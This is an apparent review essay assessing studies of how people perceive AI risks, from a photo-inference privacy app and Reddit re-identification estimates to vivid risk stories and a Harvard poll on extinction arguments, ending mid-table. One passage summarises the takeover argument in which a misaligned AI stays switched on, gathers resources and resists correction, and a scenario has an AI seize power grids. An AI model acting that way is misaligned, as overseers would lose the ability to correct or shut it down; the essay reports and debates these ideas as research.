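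Participants first rated, on a five-point scale, how comfortable they would be with giving a social media company access to their photos, calendar, contacts and location. They then installed the app and gave it the same access. The app selected up to ten photos, giving priority to screenshots, favourites and folders with names such as "private" or "secret". It sent these to a university's computers along with the contacts, calendar entries and phone's current location, and two freely available AI models there searched for signs of the owner's health, politics, relationships and habits. After just under three minutes, participants saw five inferences, one at a time, and rated how accurate each was and how comfortable they felt about it. They then saw the reasoning behind each inference, deleted the app and answered the opening questions again.

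The app inferred that one participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and took the drug Concerta, and showed them the calendar entry it had used as evidence, "Happy 2 Months on Concerta". An entry for an ultrasound revealed that another participant's sister-in-law was pregnant, though she had not agreed to take part in the study. Some inferences were wrong, but the errors would matter little to an advertiser. For example, the app inferred from a photo that one participant owned a horse or rode often, when the photo showed their daughter.

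Participants rated 49% of the inferences as accurate, another 17% as somewhat accurate, and 31% as inaccurate to some degree. A third of the errors were about income, often because the models inferred that anyone in a prosperous neighbourhood was prosperous. Radway and colleagues compare these figures with an earlier finding that large data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, were right 24% of the time. The comparison favours PRIVA-SEE because the brokers were guessing people's sex and age bracket, whereas PRIVA-SEE could choose whatever subject the data made easiest. About a quarter of its inferences were also about "you or someone close to you", and these are much easier to get right than inferences about one person.

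Radway and colleagues measured the change in comfort with a statistical model for ordered answers. For photos, the odds of a more comfortable answer (the chance of one divided by the chance of not getting one) fell to about a third of what they had been, a change of −1.13 in the natural logarithm of the odds. The last two columns below show the model's estimate of the chance that a typical participant who gave the inferences average ratings would feel somewhat or very comfortable with sharing.

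| Type of data | Change in log-odds | Odds afterwards as a share of odds before | Chance of feeling comfortable before | Chance of feeling comfortable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | −1.13 | 0.32 | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar | −0.82 | 0.44 | 41% | 24% |
| Location | −0.73 | 0.48 | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | −0.52 | 0.60 | 19% | 12% |

Comfort fell most among participants who disliked the inferences they saw. Radway and colleagues also report that it fell more when people thought the inferences were accurate, but their results don't establish this. For three of the four types of data, the margin of error includes zero effect. For the fourth, contacts, the margin is dozens of times narrower, even though the data come from the same 465 people, which suggests an error in the calculation.

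Participants felt comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. The app inferred that one participant was well off when he or she was very poor, and the participant did not want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake. So the discomfort that went with the fall in sharing was partly fear of exposure and partly dislike of being misjudged, which need different remedies.

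Asked an open question at the end, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions and 28% said they would not, a quarter of these because they were already careful. Thirteen people said they would now be more comfortable with sharing. Some participants found the experience distressing, which Radway and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of the research. *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar reactions from interviews with 17 Chinese users about what AI can infer from their videos. Five described fear, shock or a sense of violation, including one who was "dumbfounded" when a model named the street in a photo of a pigeon.

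PRIVA-SEE's large sample can't make up for the lack of a comparison group. Participants answered the same four questions twice in about half an hour, with a vivid demonstration of privacy risk in between, so a demand effect is likely. Radway and colleagues recognise that some may have exaggerated their concern. A second group that only read about what apps can infer could have shown whether seeing one's own data adds anything to being told.

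The study also recorded no later decision about permissions. The decision it did observe suggests a willingness to grant them, since all 465 participants gave an unfamiliar app access to their phones for $15. This wasn't necessarily careless, because a university had promised to delete the data. About half of the eligible people whom the researchers approached had declined or dropped out, but those who stayed scored about the same on a standard privacy questionnaire as people in earlier studies.

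Whether greater caution is better calibrated depends on what companies do with access to people's photos. PRIVA-SEE shows what is possible with modest computers and public models, and Radway and colleagues reasonably argue that a large company could do more. But PRIVA-SEE doesn't show how many apps run such an analysis. A person who now refuses to give a photo app access to her photos may have avoided a real danger or only lost a useful app.

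### A number for how recognisable a post is

People often write under a pseudonym about divorce, illness or trouble at work on the discussion site Reddit. A woman who mentions that she lives in the United States could be any of about 170 million people. If she adds that she plays tennis, she could be any of about 11 million, and giving her age, state and the name of her local court would shrink the group much further. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ritter and colleagues (2026) studied how to show people such figures, which they call population risk estimates.

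The estimate, *k*, is the number of people who fit every detail the post reveals. The formula is *k* = *N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …, where *N* is the population and each *p* is the share of the remaining people who fit the next detail. For the tennis player, the second share is 11 million divided by 170 million, or about 6.5%. A reader who knows nothing else and picks one of these *k* people at random has a 1/*k* chance of picking the author.

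Krsek and colleagues used comic strips instead of a working tool. In each strip, a character wants to post on Reddit, worries about who might recognise them and runs the draft through a program that estimates the risk. In one, Emma wants advice about a former partner who is harassing her. The program's output came in five versions: the plain number, a meter, a rating of low, moderate or high, a breakdown by who might recognise the author, and a breakdown by how much each detail added to the risk. The last panel of each strip was empty. Forty-four American Reddit users saw three strips each and wrote what happened next, producing 132 stories.

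In 98 of the stories, the estimate changed how the character saw the risk, and in 63 of those it also caused anxiety, worry or distress. Most often, in 87 stories, the character edited the post. In 25, the character gave up on posting, deleted the post or left Reddit. Seventy-nine stories ended with the character safe from recognition, but in 18 of these that was because the character hadn't posted. One participant had Emma delete her draft and shut her laptop without the help she needed, wondering whether she could ever ask for advice online.

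These stories are weak evidence about behaviour, because it is easy to make a fictional character sensible or frightened. They are better evidence about whether people understand the number, since the participants had to read it themselves. Seven misread the risk. One saw an estimate of 100, which meant that 100 people fit the description, and thought it meant that recognition was 100% certain. Another thought that 100 was the highest possible score. Both mistakes make the risk look greater than it is.

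The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A participant who saw an estimate of 20 was reassured that the details matched "only 1 in every 20 people worldwide". That would be about 400 million people, among whom one person would be hard to identify, but the estimate meant 20 people in total.

Krsek and colleagues recommend replacing the bare number with a plain sentence saying, for example, that the post could narrow the author down to 20 people, "a moderate privacy risk". They also want the program to explain how someone might use the details and to suggest safer wording, since many characters knew they were at risk but not what to change. The word "moderate" may still mislead. The former partner Emma fears already has her in mind, so one familiar detail may be enough for him to recognize her. The same *k* can be reassuring about a curious reader but is nearly meaningless as a measure of the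 risk from him.

### A map of facial recognition

The Atlas of AI Risks starts with a technology, whereas the other tools start with one person's data. It covers uses of that technology that visitors may never have thought of. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) developed it at Nokia Bell Labs, using facial recognition as the example.

They started by asking 40 Americans with an interest in technology to write to regulators requesting a ban on some uses of facial recognition or the wider adoption of others. Together the 40 thought of only 22 uses. The most common were unlocking devices (mentioned by eight people), identifying suspects and catching fugitives. The participants also named 18 risks, eight benefits and nine precautions. Most of the risks, such as discrimination and mass surveillance, concerned society as a whole, and few concerned technical failure or how people use the systems.

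Li and colleagues found nearly the reverse with their imaginary chatbot, where people mostly named faulty output and rarely mentioned malicious use. The tasks differ, but one possible reason is that people see a chatbot's errors on their own screens and learn about facial recognition mainly through public debate. If so, the risks people overlook depend on how they came to know a technology, and no single list of them will suit every kind of AI.

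To fill the gaps, Bogucka and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write descriptions of 138 uses with their risks, benefits and precautions. Eight specialists, two of the paper's authors and six colleagues from their company, checked the results and accepted 93% of the risks and 82% of the benefits. A map of risks can correct people's judgement only if its contents are right, but even these specialists often disagreed about them. Their agreement on the risks was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

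A visitor to the Atlas first sees 138 dots, one for each use, with similar uses close together. A short guided story explains what facial recognition does and colours in the everyday uses, which make up nearly half of the dots. The dots then separate into groups by risk level under the EU's AI Act: ten unacceptable, 66 high and 62 limited or low. After that, the visitor can freely point at any dot to see a drawing and the risk level, or click it to open a card with the benefits, the risks and possible ways to reduce those risks.

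Bogucka and colleagues then ran the only randomised experiment on any of these tools. They recruited 140 people who resembled the American population in age, sex and ethnicity, and assigned half to the Atlas and half to a standard dashboard. The dashboard also grouped uses by similarity and let people search them, but it had no guided story or cards. Before seeing either tool, participants wrote an e-mail asking policymakers to stop some uses of facial recognition and approve others. They then wrote another with their assigned tool in front of them.

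Among Atlas users, 53% agreed that it helped them understand both the risks and the benefits, compared with 32% of dashboard users. With 70 people in each group, the true difference could be from about 5 to 37 percentage points. The Atlas scored 68 out of 100 for ease of use, against 50 for the dashboard, and people spent longer with it. Bogucka and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of engagement, though the Atlas contained more to read. Some participants said the Atlas had not helped them because they already held strong opinions about facial recognition.

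The Atlas probably caused the difference in ratings. But that result was rather predictable, because the Atlas was designed to show risks beside benefits and the dashboard didn't do this. People can also feel that they understand a risk without judging it any better, much as the ChatGPT users overestimated their scores on the logic test. The e-mails could have provided a firmer test. A reader who didn't know which tool each person had used could have counted the risks in the first and second e-mails and judged whether the arguments had improved. The paper reports no such comparison, so although this is the best-designed trial of these tools, it provides the least evidence about whether anyone noticed a risk they had missed before.

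### From one visible risk to the next

A display can show only the risks its designers thought of. This limitation would matter less if the display also made people more alert in general, because someone who saw a flagged phone number might then notice the unflagged diagnosis in the next line. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested this by leaving health and financial details out of their panel's detector to see whether the students would look for them unprompted.

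Hadi Nezhad and colleagues found only one student who did. She was also the only one who had trimmed e-mails in the first session, before seeing the panel, so the panel may not have caused her vigilance. Four others noticed something the panel had missed, such as a bank account number, or suspected there might be more, but did nothing about it. A note at the bottom of the panel stated that the list might be incomplete, and the two students who praised it were both among these four.

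Some narrower effects carried over. After seeing the panel at least once, four of the ten students, including the vigilant one, began removing personal details before pressing send. They mostly removed obvious details, such as a name at the top of a document. The panel seems to have started a habit of removing the kinds of data it flagged, but to have done little about other kinds. This evidence is only suggestive because the sample was so small.

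One explanation is that people assume a list of problems is complete, so they feel they have finished once they clear it. A single precaution can also make people feel they have done enough. One student opted out of training and turned off the chatbot's memory, then stopped using the panel to anonymise anything because he thought the company would lose a great deal of money if it broke its promise. But the promise covered only training, and a leak of stored conversations would still expose the names. In the task where he turned off the memory, he also told the chatbot to replace everyone's name in a set of e-mails, but by then the names were already being sent to the company.

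PRIVA-SEE doesn't establish whether concern about one risk spreads to others. Participants became less comfortable sharing all four types of data, but the app had used all four, so concern may not have spread from one type to another. Krsek and colleagues' study suggests that a warning about one danger can make people think of others. In 11 of its 132 stories, participants imagined threats that the comic strip had not mentioned, and in one of these a man who wanted to post about politics began to fear for his family. In these stories, though, the warning made the characters more worried without making them better at judging which dangers were likely.

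Making privacy risks visible may not make users more alert to other risks of AI, such as false answers, and may even make them less alert. Users have limited attention, and Hadi Nezhad and colleagues ask whether people who are busy with a privacy panel will put less effort into checking the chatbot's replies. To test this, researchers could give the panel to a random half of a large group, plant an account number that the panel doesn't flag in the document and a wrong figure in the chatbot's reply, and count how many people in each half notice them.

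## Stories with a victim and imagined failures

Privacy panels cannot show people harms that have so far happened only to strangers or to nobody. Researchers and campaigners tell stories about these harms instead, on the theory that people underrate some risks because they have never pictured them. In the online forum post *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, a user who sympathises with people worried about AI admits, "I struggle to picture what an AI catastrophe could actually look like".

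### One victim or many

Tabi Ward tested such stories for her honours thesis. The psychologist Michael Noetel, who worked on the study with her, describes it in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*. The short stories covered risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave the scale of the problem in statistics. For deepfakes, the victim version might follow a woman who finds her face in a fake video, while the statistical version might give the number of people this happens to. ChatGPT wrote the first drafts in June 2023, and the researchers edited them to keep the two versions alike in length, tone and everything else.

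The researchers recruited 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one story. Noetel doesn't say how the researchers assigned the stories, though random assignment is normal in such experiments.

Concern rose after both versions of the story, but it rose more after the version about one victim. Noetel gives no figure for the general rise. Everyone read about an AI harm, so there was no comparison group to show how much of the rise was a demand effect, in which people give the answers they think researchers want. The difference between the two versions is more trustworthy because both sets of readers could guess equally well what the researchers hoped to find.

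That difference was very small, at 0.06 points on the concern scale. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 1.6% of the time, which corresponds to a *t* (the difference divided by its standard error) of about 2.4. For two groups of equal size, *d* is roughly 2*t*/√*N*, where *N* is the number of participants, so *d* ≈ 2 × 2.4 / √1,794 ≈ 0.11. The typical reader of a victim's story would be more concerned than about 54% of those who read the statistics.

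Noetel attributes the difference to vividness. Participants rated the victims' stories as more vivid, and Noetel used a mediation analysis, as Said and colleagues did for their texts about AI, to estimate how much of the effect this explained. Replacing a victim with statistics lowered concern by 0.06 points. Vividness accounted for 0.04 of that drop, and how controllable the risk seemed accounted for almost none. Noetel calls this full mediation because the remaining 0.02 could be due to chance. But the margin of error around the 0.02 also includes 0.06, the size of the whole effect, so vividness may explain only part of it. Some readers may also have called a story vivid because it had worried them.

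(A caption in the post has the victims' stories as the less vivid ones. This contradicts the text and must be a slip, since a less vivid story could not have raised concern through its vividness unless vividness made people less concerned.)

The experiment drew on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to feel and give more for one particular person in need than for a large group with the same need. Charities that put a single child on a poster rely on it. But the evidence for the effect has weakened. In 2024 Maier and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on donations to identifiable and statistical victims, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed. The type of victim explained between 0 and 0.3% of the variation in the results. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the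 Identified Victim Effect*, repeated another classic experiment with 2,003 Americans and also found no support for the effect.

These replications concerned giving money, so they don't refute a finding about worry. But a *d* of 0.11 also amounts to about 0.3% of the variation. All three results are compatible with a real effect that is too small to matter much when deciding whether to present a victim or a statistic. The AI stories are from 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. Readers today have probably heard more about deepfakes and harmful chatbots, so they might learn less from the same stories.

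### Vividness without a victim, and without accuracy

Extinction is hard to present through a victim. As Noetel points out, it could affect billions of people but has not happened, so its victims are necessarily statistical. A writer can invent a character and follow her through humanity's last week, but her death would look much like a death in any other disaster. Her story would not show that nobody is left afterwards, which is what sets extinction apart.

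A story about an invented victim can still be effective. The most compelling of Ward's stories was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others were taken from news reports. This is weak evidence that invented cases work as well as real ones, because it is a single story and nerve agents are frightening whoever designs them.

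Noetel suggests replacing puzzling examples of existential risk with ones that are easier to imagine. In one well-known example, an AI is asked to copy a strawberry down to its cells, and few readers can see why that would be dangerous. More people can imagine AI systems that do paid work, rent more computers with the earnings and soon number in the billions. One reader of the post objected that the strawberry example was meant to illustrate a technical problem, not to alarm anyone. Another, commenting on a copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the result applied to existential risk, because very specific scenarios seem to backfire.

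Realism can also backfire. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* (2026) reports that lifelike AI-generated pictures of disasters aroused much more fear, sadness and guilt than less realistic ones. People who felt these emotions more strongly were also more willing to make sacrifices for the climate. But support fell when viewers suspected that the pictures were artificial. A campaign about the dangers of AI would be especially likely to raise that suspicion if it used AI to illustrate them.

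A story that succeeds in raising concern may still mislead people. Noetel warns that vividness can be overdone, and suggests that the television drama *Chernobyl* may have left people too afraid of nuclear power. Viewers remember the burning reactor but have no such memory of the reactors that ran for decades without an accident. Noetel and his colleagues take no position on whether more concern about AI is good. Their experiment couldn't settle the question, because it measured how worried people were but not how worried they should be. The reader who defended the strawberry argued that concern is a poor target unless people have also understood something true.

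One possible safeguard is to give the facts along with the story. Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues report in *Pairing Facts with Imagined Consequences Improves Pandemic-Related Risk Perception* that this combination improved how people perceived the risks of the pandemic. It should work better for a risk that can be measured, such as a chatbot's error rate, than for extinction, where the available facts are conflicting forecasts.

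### Thirteen people and a catastrophe

Meier and colleagues, who supplied the idea of explaining away a known danger, used invented disasters to look for risk denial in conversation. They interviewed a convenience sample of 13 people from fields including finance, technology and public administration. Each participant read one of three scenarios. In the first, set in 2032, an AI system called EnergizeAI takes over the power grids of five countries and blacks out their largest cities two weeks later. In the second, a bank's algorithm mistakes poor customers' spending for suspicious activity and blocks their payments. In the third, an AI system releases the medical and financial records of 500 million people on public networks.

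Participants rated eight statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree) before reading the scenario and again afterwards. An interview followed. They then saw a newspaper headline on the same subject, rated the statements a third time and talked further. The interviews took about half an hour. The paper gives average ratings for four of the statements:

| Statement | Before | After the scenario | After the headline |
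|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my well-being | 4.67 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| AI is good for humanity | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| AI presents significant risks to privacy | 7.92 | 8.75 | 8.83 |
| Companies need stricter regulation | 8.25 | 9.42 | 9.33 |

All four changes were statistically significant by the usual standard, but that standard is too lenient for a study that tests eight statements, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Only the change in ratings of whether AI is good for humanity would remain significant under a strict correction. The paper gives no figures for the other four statements, including the one closest to denial, that AI poses no real threat to humanity. The averages also fit 12 people rather than 13, since 12 ratings that total 56 average 4.67, and no whole-number total divided by 13 gives that figure.

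Meier and colleagues' averages suggest that the scenario did more than the headline to raise awareness of privacy risks. Across 12 people, the privacy ratings rose by ten points in total after the scenario and by one more after the headline. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the headline did more. The study can't separate the two effects, because everyone who saw the headline had already read a scenario.

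The study also can't show that the scenarios caused the changes. The researchers wrote frightening scenarios to provoke fear or defensive excuses, then asked the same questions again within minutes, which made their interest fairly obvious. A second group that discussed AI for half an hour without reading about a disaster would have helped. A convenience sample of 13 can't show how common an attitude is, but it can show that the attitude exists and how people explain it, and the interviews are more useful for this than the ratings.

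### Resignation

Meier and colleagues had expected denial, and some participants did sound optimistic. One thought AI would mainly benefit their work and saw no significant risk. More often, participants knew about manipulation, lost privacy and lost jobs but pushed these worries aside because they saw no alternative or felt they had no control. "Why expend the effort?" one asked. The researchers call this resigned acceptance. They don't link quotations to individuals, so it's unclear how many of the 13 participants felt this way, or whether the same person was hopeful about work and resigned about everything else.

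Resignation differs from risk-blindness because a resigned person may judge the risk correctly. She may also be right that she can do little about it alone. But to others she looks like someone who has never thought about the risk, since both keep using the product without complaining. Resignation may also lead to risk-blindness over time, because someone who believes nothing can be done has little reason to learn more.

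People can't weigh a harm that hasn't occurred to them, but a story can help them imagine it. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) compared the harms named by a control group, by people who only read a story and by people who also discussed one. In the control group, worse health, loss of a service and invasion of privacy made up 79% of the answers. The paper measures variety by Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where each *p* is the share of answers that name one type of harm. Entropy was 2.33 in the control group, 2.93 among the readers and 3.70 among those who discussed the story. These values are equivalent to about 5, 8 and 13 equally common types of harm (2 to the power of *H*), out of a possible 17. Some types, including political harms, came up only in the discussion group. A more varied list of harms isn't necessarily more accurate.

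Stories can also hold the attention of people who know the field. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of AI practitioners and responsible AI (RAI), found that practitioners who read stories written to be memorable spent far longer looking for harms than those who read plainer stories and mostly skimmed them.

Resigned readers can already imagine AI going wrong, and a more vivid story might only confirm to them that the situation is hopeless. The scenarios Meier and colleagues used leave ordinary people with little to do except panic, protest or close their accounts. In the bank scenario, regulators consult for 20 days before they step in. Even so, support for stricter regulation was higher after people read these stories. Agreeing with a statement takes no effort, but someone who thought AI was wholly beyond control would have little reason to ask for rules. The participants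 may have felt powerless as individuals while believing that governments could act. That would fit the American surveys cited in *The guarded engagement loop* (2026), in which most people want more control over how AI is used in their lives.

A story might therefore do more for resigned people if it included something they could do. The closest test comes from outside AI risk. For *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a program that asks people about their lives, writes the opening of a story in which a policy failure affects them, and suggests phrases as they continue it. In one experiment, 894 Americans were randomly assigned to write about a cyberattack on satellites with the program, read an expert's story about such an attack, or use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Those who imagined the attack in their own lives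 felt 0.38 SD closer to the risk than those who read the expert's story. Their stated intentions to oppose politicians and ballot measures that would cut satellite security were also 0.41 SD stronger.

An earlier experiment with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding produced almost the same gain in closeness, 0.36 SD, but support for funding rose by only 0.16 SD. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. AI in general is probably more like science funding, since most Americans have a view of it. A particular AI risk they have never considered may be more like the satellites.

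Both experiments measured what people said immediately after writing, and neither measured whether they felt less powerless. In about 23% of the favourable comments on the satellite story, participants described rehearsing what they would do in an attack. The 14-month wait for a specialist in the science story helped some participants imagine the cuts but struck others as unbelievable, much as the LessWrong reader feared. Some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they overlooked the policy. In about a sixth of the critical comments on the satellite story, participants objected that it described the disruption without explaining how the attack had caused it or how better policy could have prevented it, which is what a resigned reader would most need to know.

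## Arguments about human extinction

Readers can dismiss a whole story about AI if it seems far-fetched, but to dismiss an argument they have to decide which step is wrong. Arguments might therefore be a good way to warn people about extinction, which has no past victims to describe and no error rate to quote. In one of the two main tests of such arguments, political scientists in Zurich showed headlines to thousands of people and used comparison groups, but headlines contain hardly any argument. In the other, a Harvard audience heard an hour of argument, but there was no comparison group.

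### The argument and the usual replies

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes to extinction. In the first, people use AI to make something lethal, such as a new pathogen, by accident or on purpose. The second, which gets more attention in the literature, can happen without malice because it is hard to specify exactly what we want. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, then found that this included his food. An AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to stay switched on, gather resources and resist any change to the goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach that way. This is called instrumental convergence. If the system could also improve its own intelligence until it far exceeded ours, people who noticed the mistake might be unable to correct it.

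Critics have simple replies. The psychologist Steven Pinker answers the threat of a malevolent and all-powerful computer by saying that we should not build one. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off, though by 2023 he was warning of existential risk from malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues accept that decisions made before a superintelligence exists could prevent a disaster, but they doubt that people could switch one off afterwards, since a superintelligence is by definition better than people at planning and persuasion. This objection holds only if AI could become superintelligent in that sense, and a person who doubts that it could can reject the conclusion without having overlooked anything.

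Experts disagree about the level of risk, so experiments can show whether an argument changes people's minds, but not whether it corrects risk-blindness or creates undue alarm.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics object to talk of extinction because, in their view, it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost privacy. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this objection, as did Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, in a 2024 interview. If they are right, a campaign that draws public attention to extinction risk could lead people to neglect these existing harms.

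Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Nobody could take part twice. In each experiment, one group read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a fourth read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

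Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They came to think this question mixed two things, so the second experiment asked separately how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

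The table shows how the extinction headlines changed ratings compared with no headlines. *P* is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least that large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjusted *P* corrects for testing that many.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
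| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

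Five headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make present harms seem less likely. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks rose, but only one increase remained statistically significant after adjustment.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the rated impact of present harms, which is consistent with distraction and narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose slightly. The margin of error around that rise runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small amount of distraction is still possible but a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm. Hoes put it better in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying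 that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz overstates the results in the opposite direction when he concludes, in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, that reading about extinction clearly increases concern about present harms. It did in the first experiment, but the evidence was much weaker in the third. A reader of the post raised the separate question of whether concern about present harms might still distract people from extinction. Answers from the group that read only about present harms could help to settle this.

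Participants thought existential risks less likely than immediate ones, regardless of what they had read. The likelihood question covered only ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 should have given it a low score. Participants could still have thought extinction likely in the long run, and they could have worried about existential risks as much as immediate ones.

More strangely, participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks such as job losses. Perhaps they had never pictured extinction, which would be a clear case of risk-blindness. But the scale stopped at 10, so anyone who had given job losses a 9 could rate extinction at most one point higher.

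### Newspapers and legislatures

Participants in these experiments could raise one rating without lowering another. Front-page space and legislative time are limited, so extinction could crowd out other harms in news coverage and policy even if it doesn't do so in individual opinion. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to make the distraction objection, draws this distinction in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. He says he was wrong about individual opinion. He also thinks the feared effect on policy hasn't happened, because campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have benefited from each other's efforts even though they are mostly unwilling to work together.

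In September 2026, the television presenter Anderson Cooper interviewed Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that humans might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026) criticized the interview in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, arguing that a constant focus on such scenarios had made the situation worse when AI was already causing harm.

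Extinction has not dominated the news, at least up to late 2024. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used GPT-4o to sort 16,312 English-language news articles that reported harms from AI, published in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%. The researchers could collect only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so some prominent newspapers may be missing. A prime-time interview also counts the same as a short item on an inside page. The percentages can't show whether stories about existential risks displaced other coverage, because nobody knows what editors would have printed instead.

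The political version of the objection has the same gap. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. They find little evidence for any of these effects. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. They also point out that frightening politicians would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

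Swoboda and colleagues cite two examples as evidence that politicians can attend to both the immediate and the catastrophic risks of AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, so they aren't neutral. But they concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from a training dataset, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

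Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns on automated decision-making, makes the strongest recent case on the other side in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that AI companies hold off regulation by pointing to future catastrophes, as tobacco companies did by asking for more research. His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. A 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document do not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the words of an open letter about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

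That sequence fits his theory, but it also fits other explanations. ChatGPT came out between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, which would be reason enough for a new list of risks. Companies also had more ordinary arguments against the act, such as its cost. Kayser-Bril also notes that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new models in 2023 kept to it. This is good evidence that they were insincere, but their warnings could still be correct.

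### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public lecture at Harvard to about 180 people. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title states its thesis about superhuman AI. He spoke alone for about 13 minutes, then with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35, and took audience questions for another 13.

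The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, recorded one of Soares's arguments, which involved crabs, factories and weapons. He said people might laugh at first but should get worried if the crabs began to make progress, and certainly "before the crabs start winning IMO gold medals". His slides showed news reports of AI models winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of an anonymous poll that audience members answered on their phones. 129 people answered before the event and 113 after it, and the researchers could match 89 who did both. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, assuming that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The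 answers depend on that assumption, so someone who is sure that governments will step in could answer 70% and still expect humanity to survive.

The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The gap arises because people chose one of seven ranges (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%), and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

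When the 89 answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 45th. It was in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range afterwards. Because each range is represented by its midpoint, the smallest possible rise was 20 points, from 50% to 70%. If 44 people had put the risk above 60% before the talk and 45 did so afterwards, one person's change of mind would have moved the median by that much.

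Twenty-nine people chose a higher range after the event, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The mean includes those 54, so it better summarizes the event's effect on the whole audience. It is still rough, because a move from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change.

After the event, people also said how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments:

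| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
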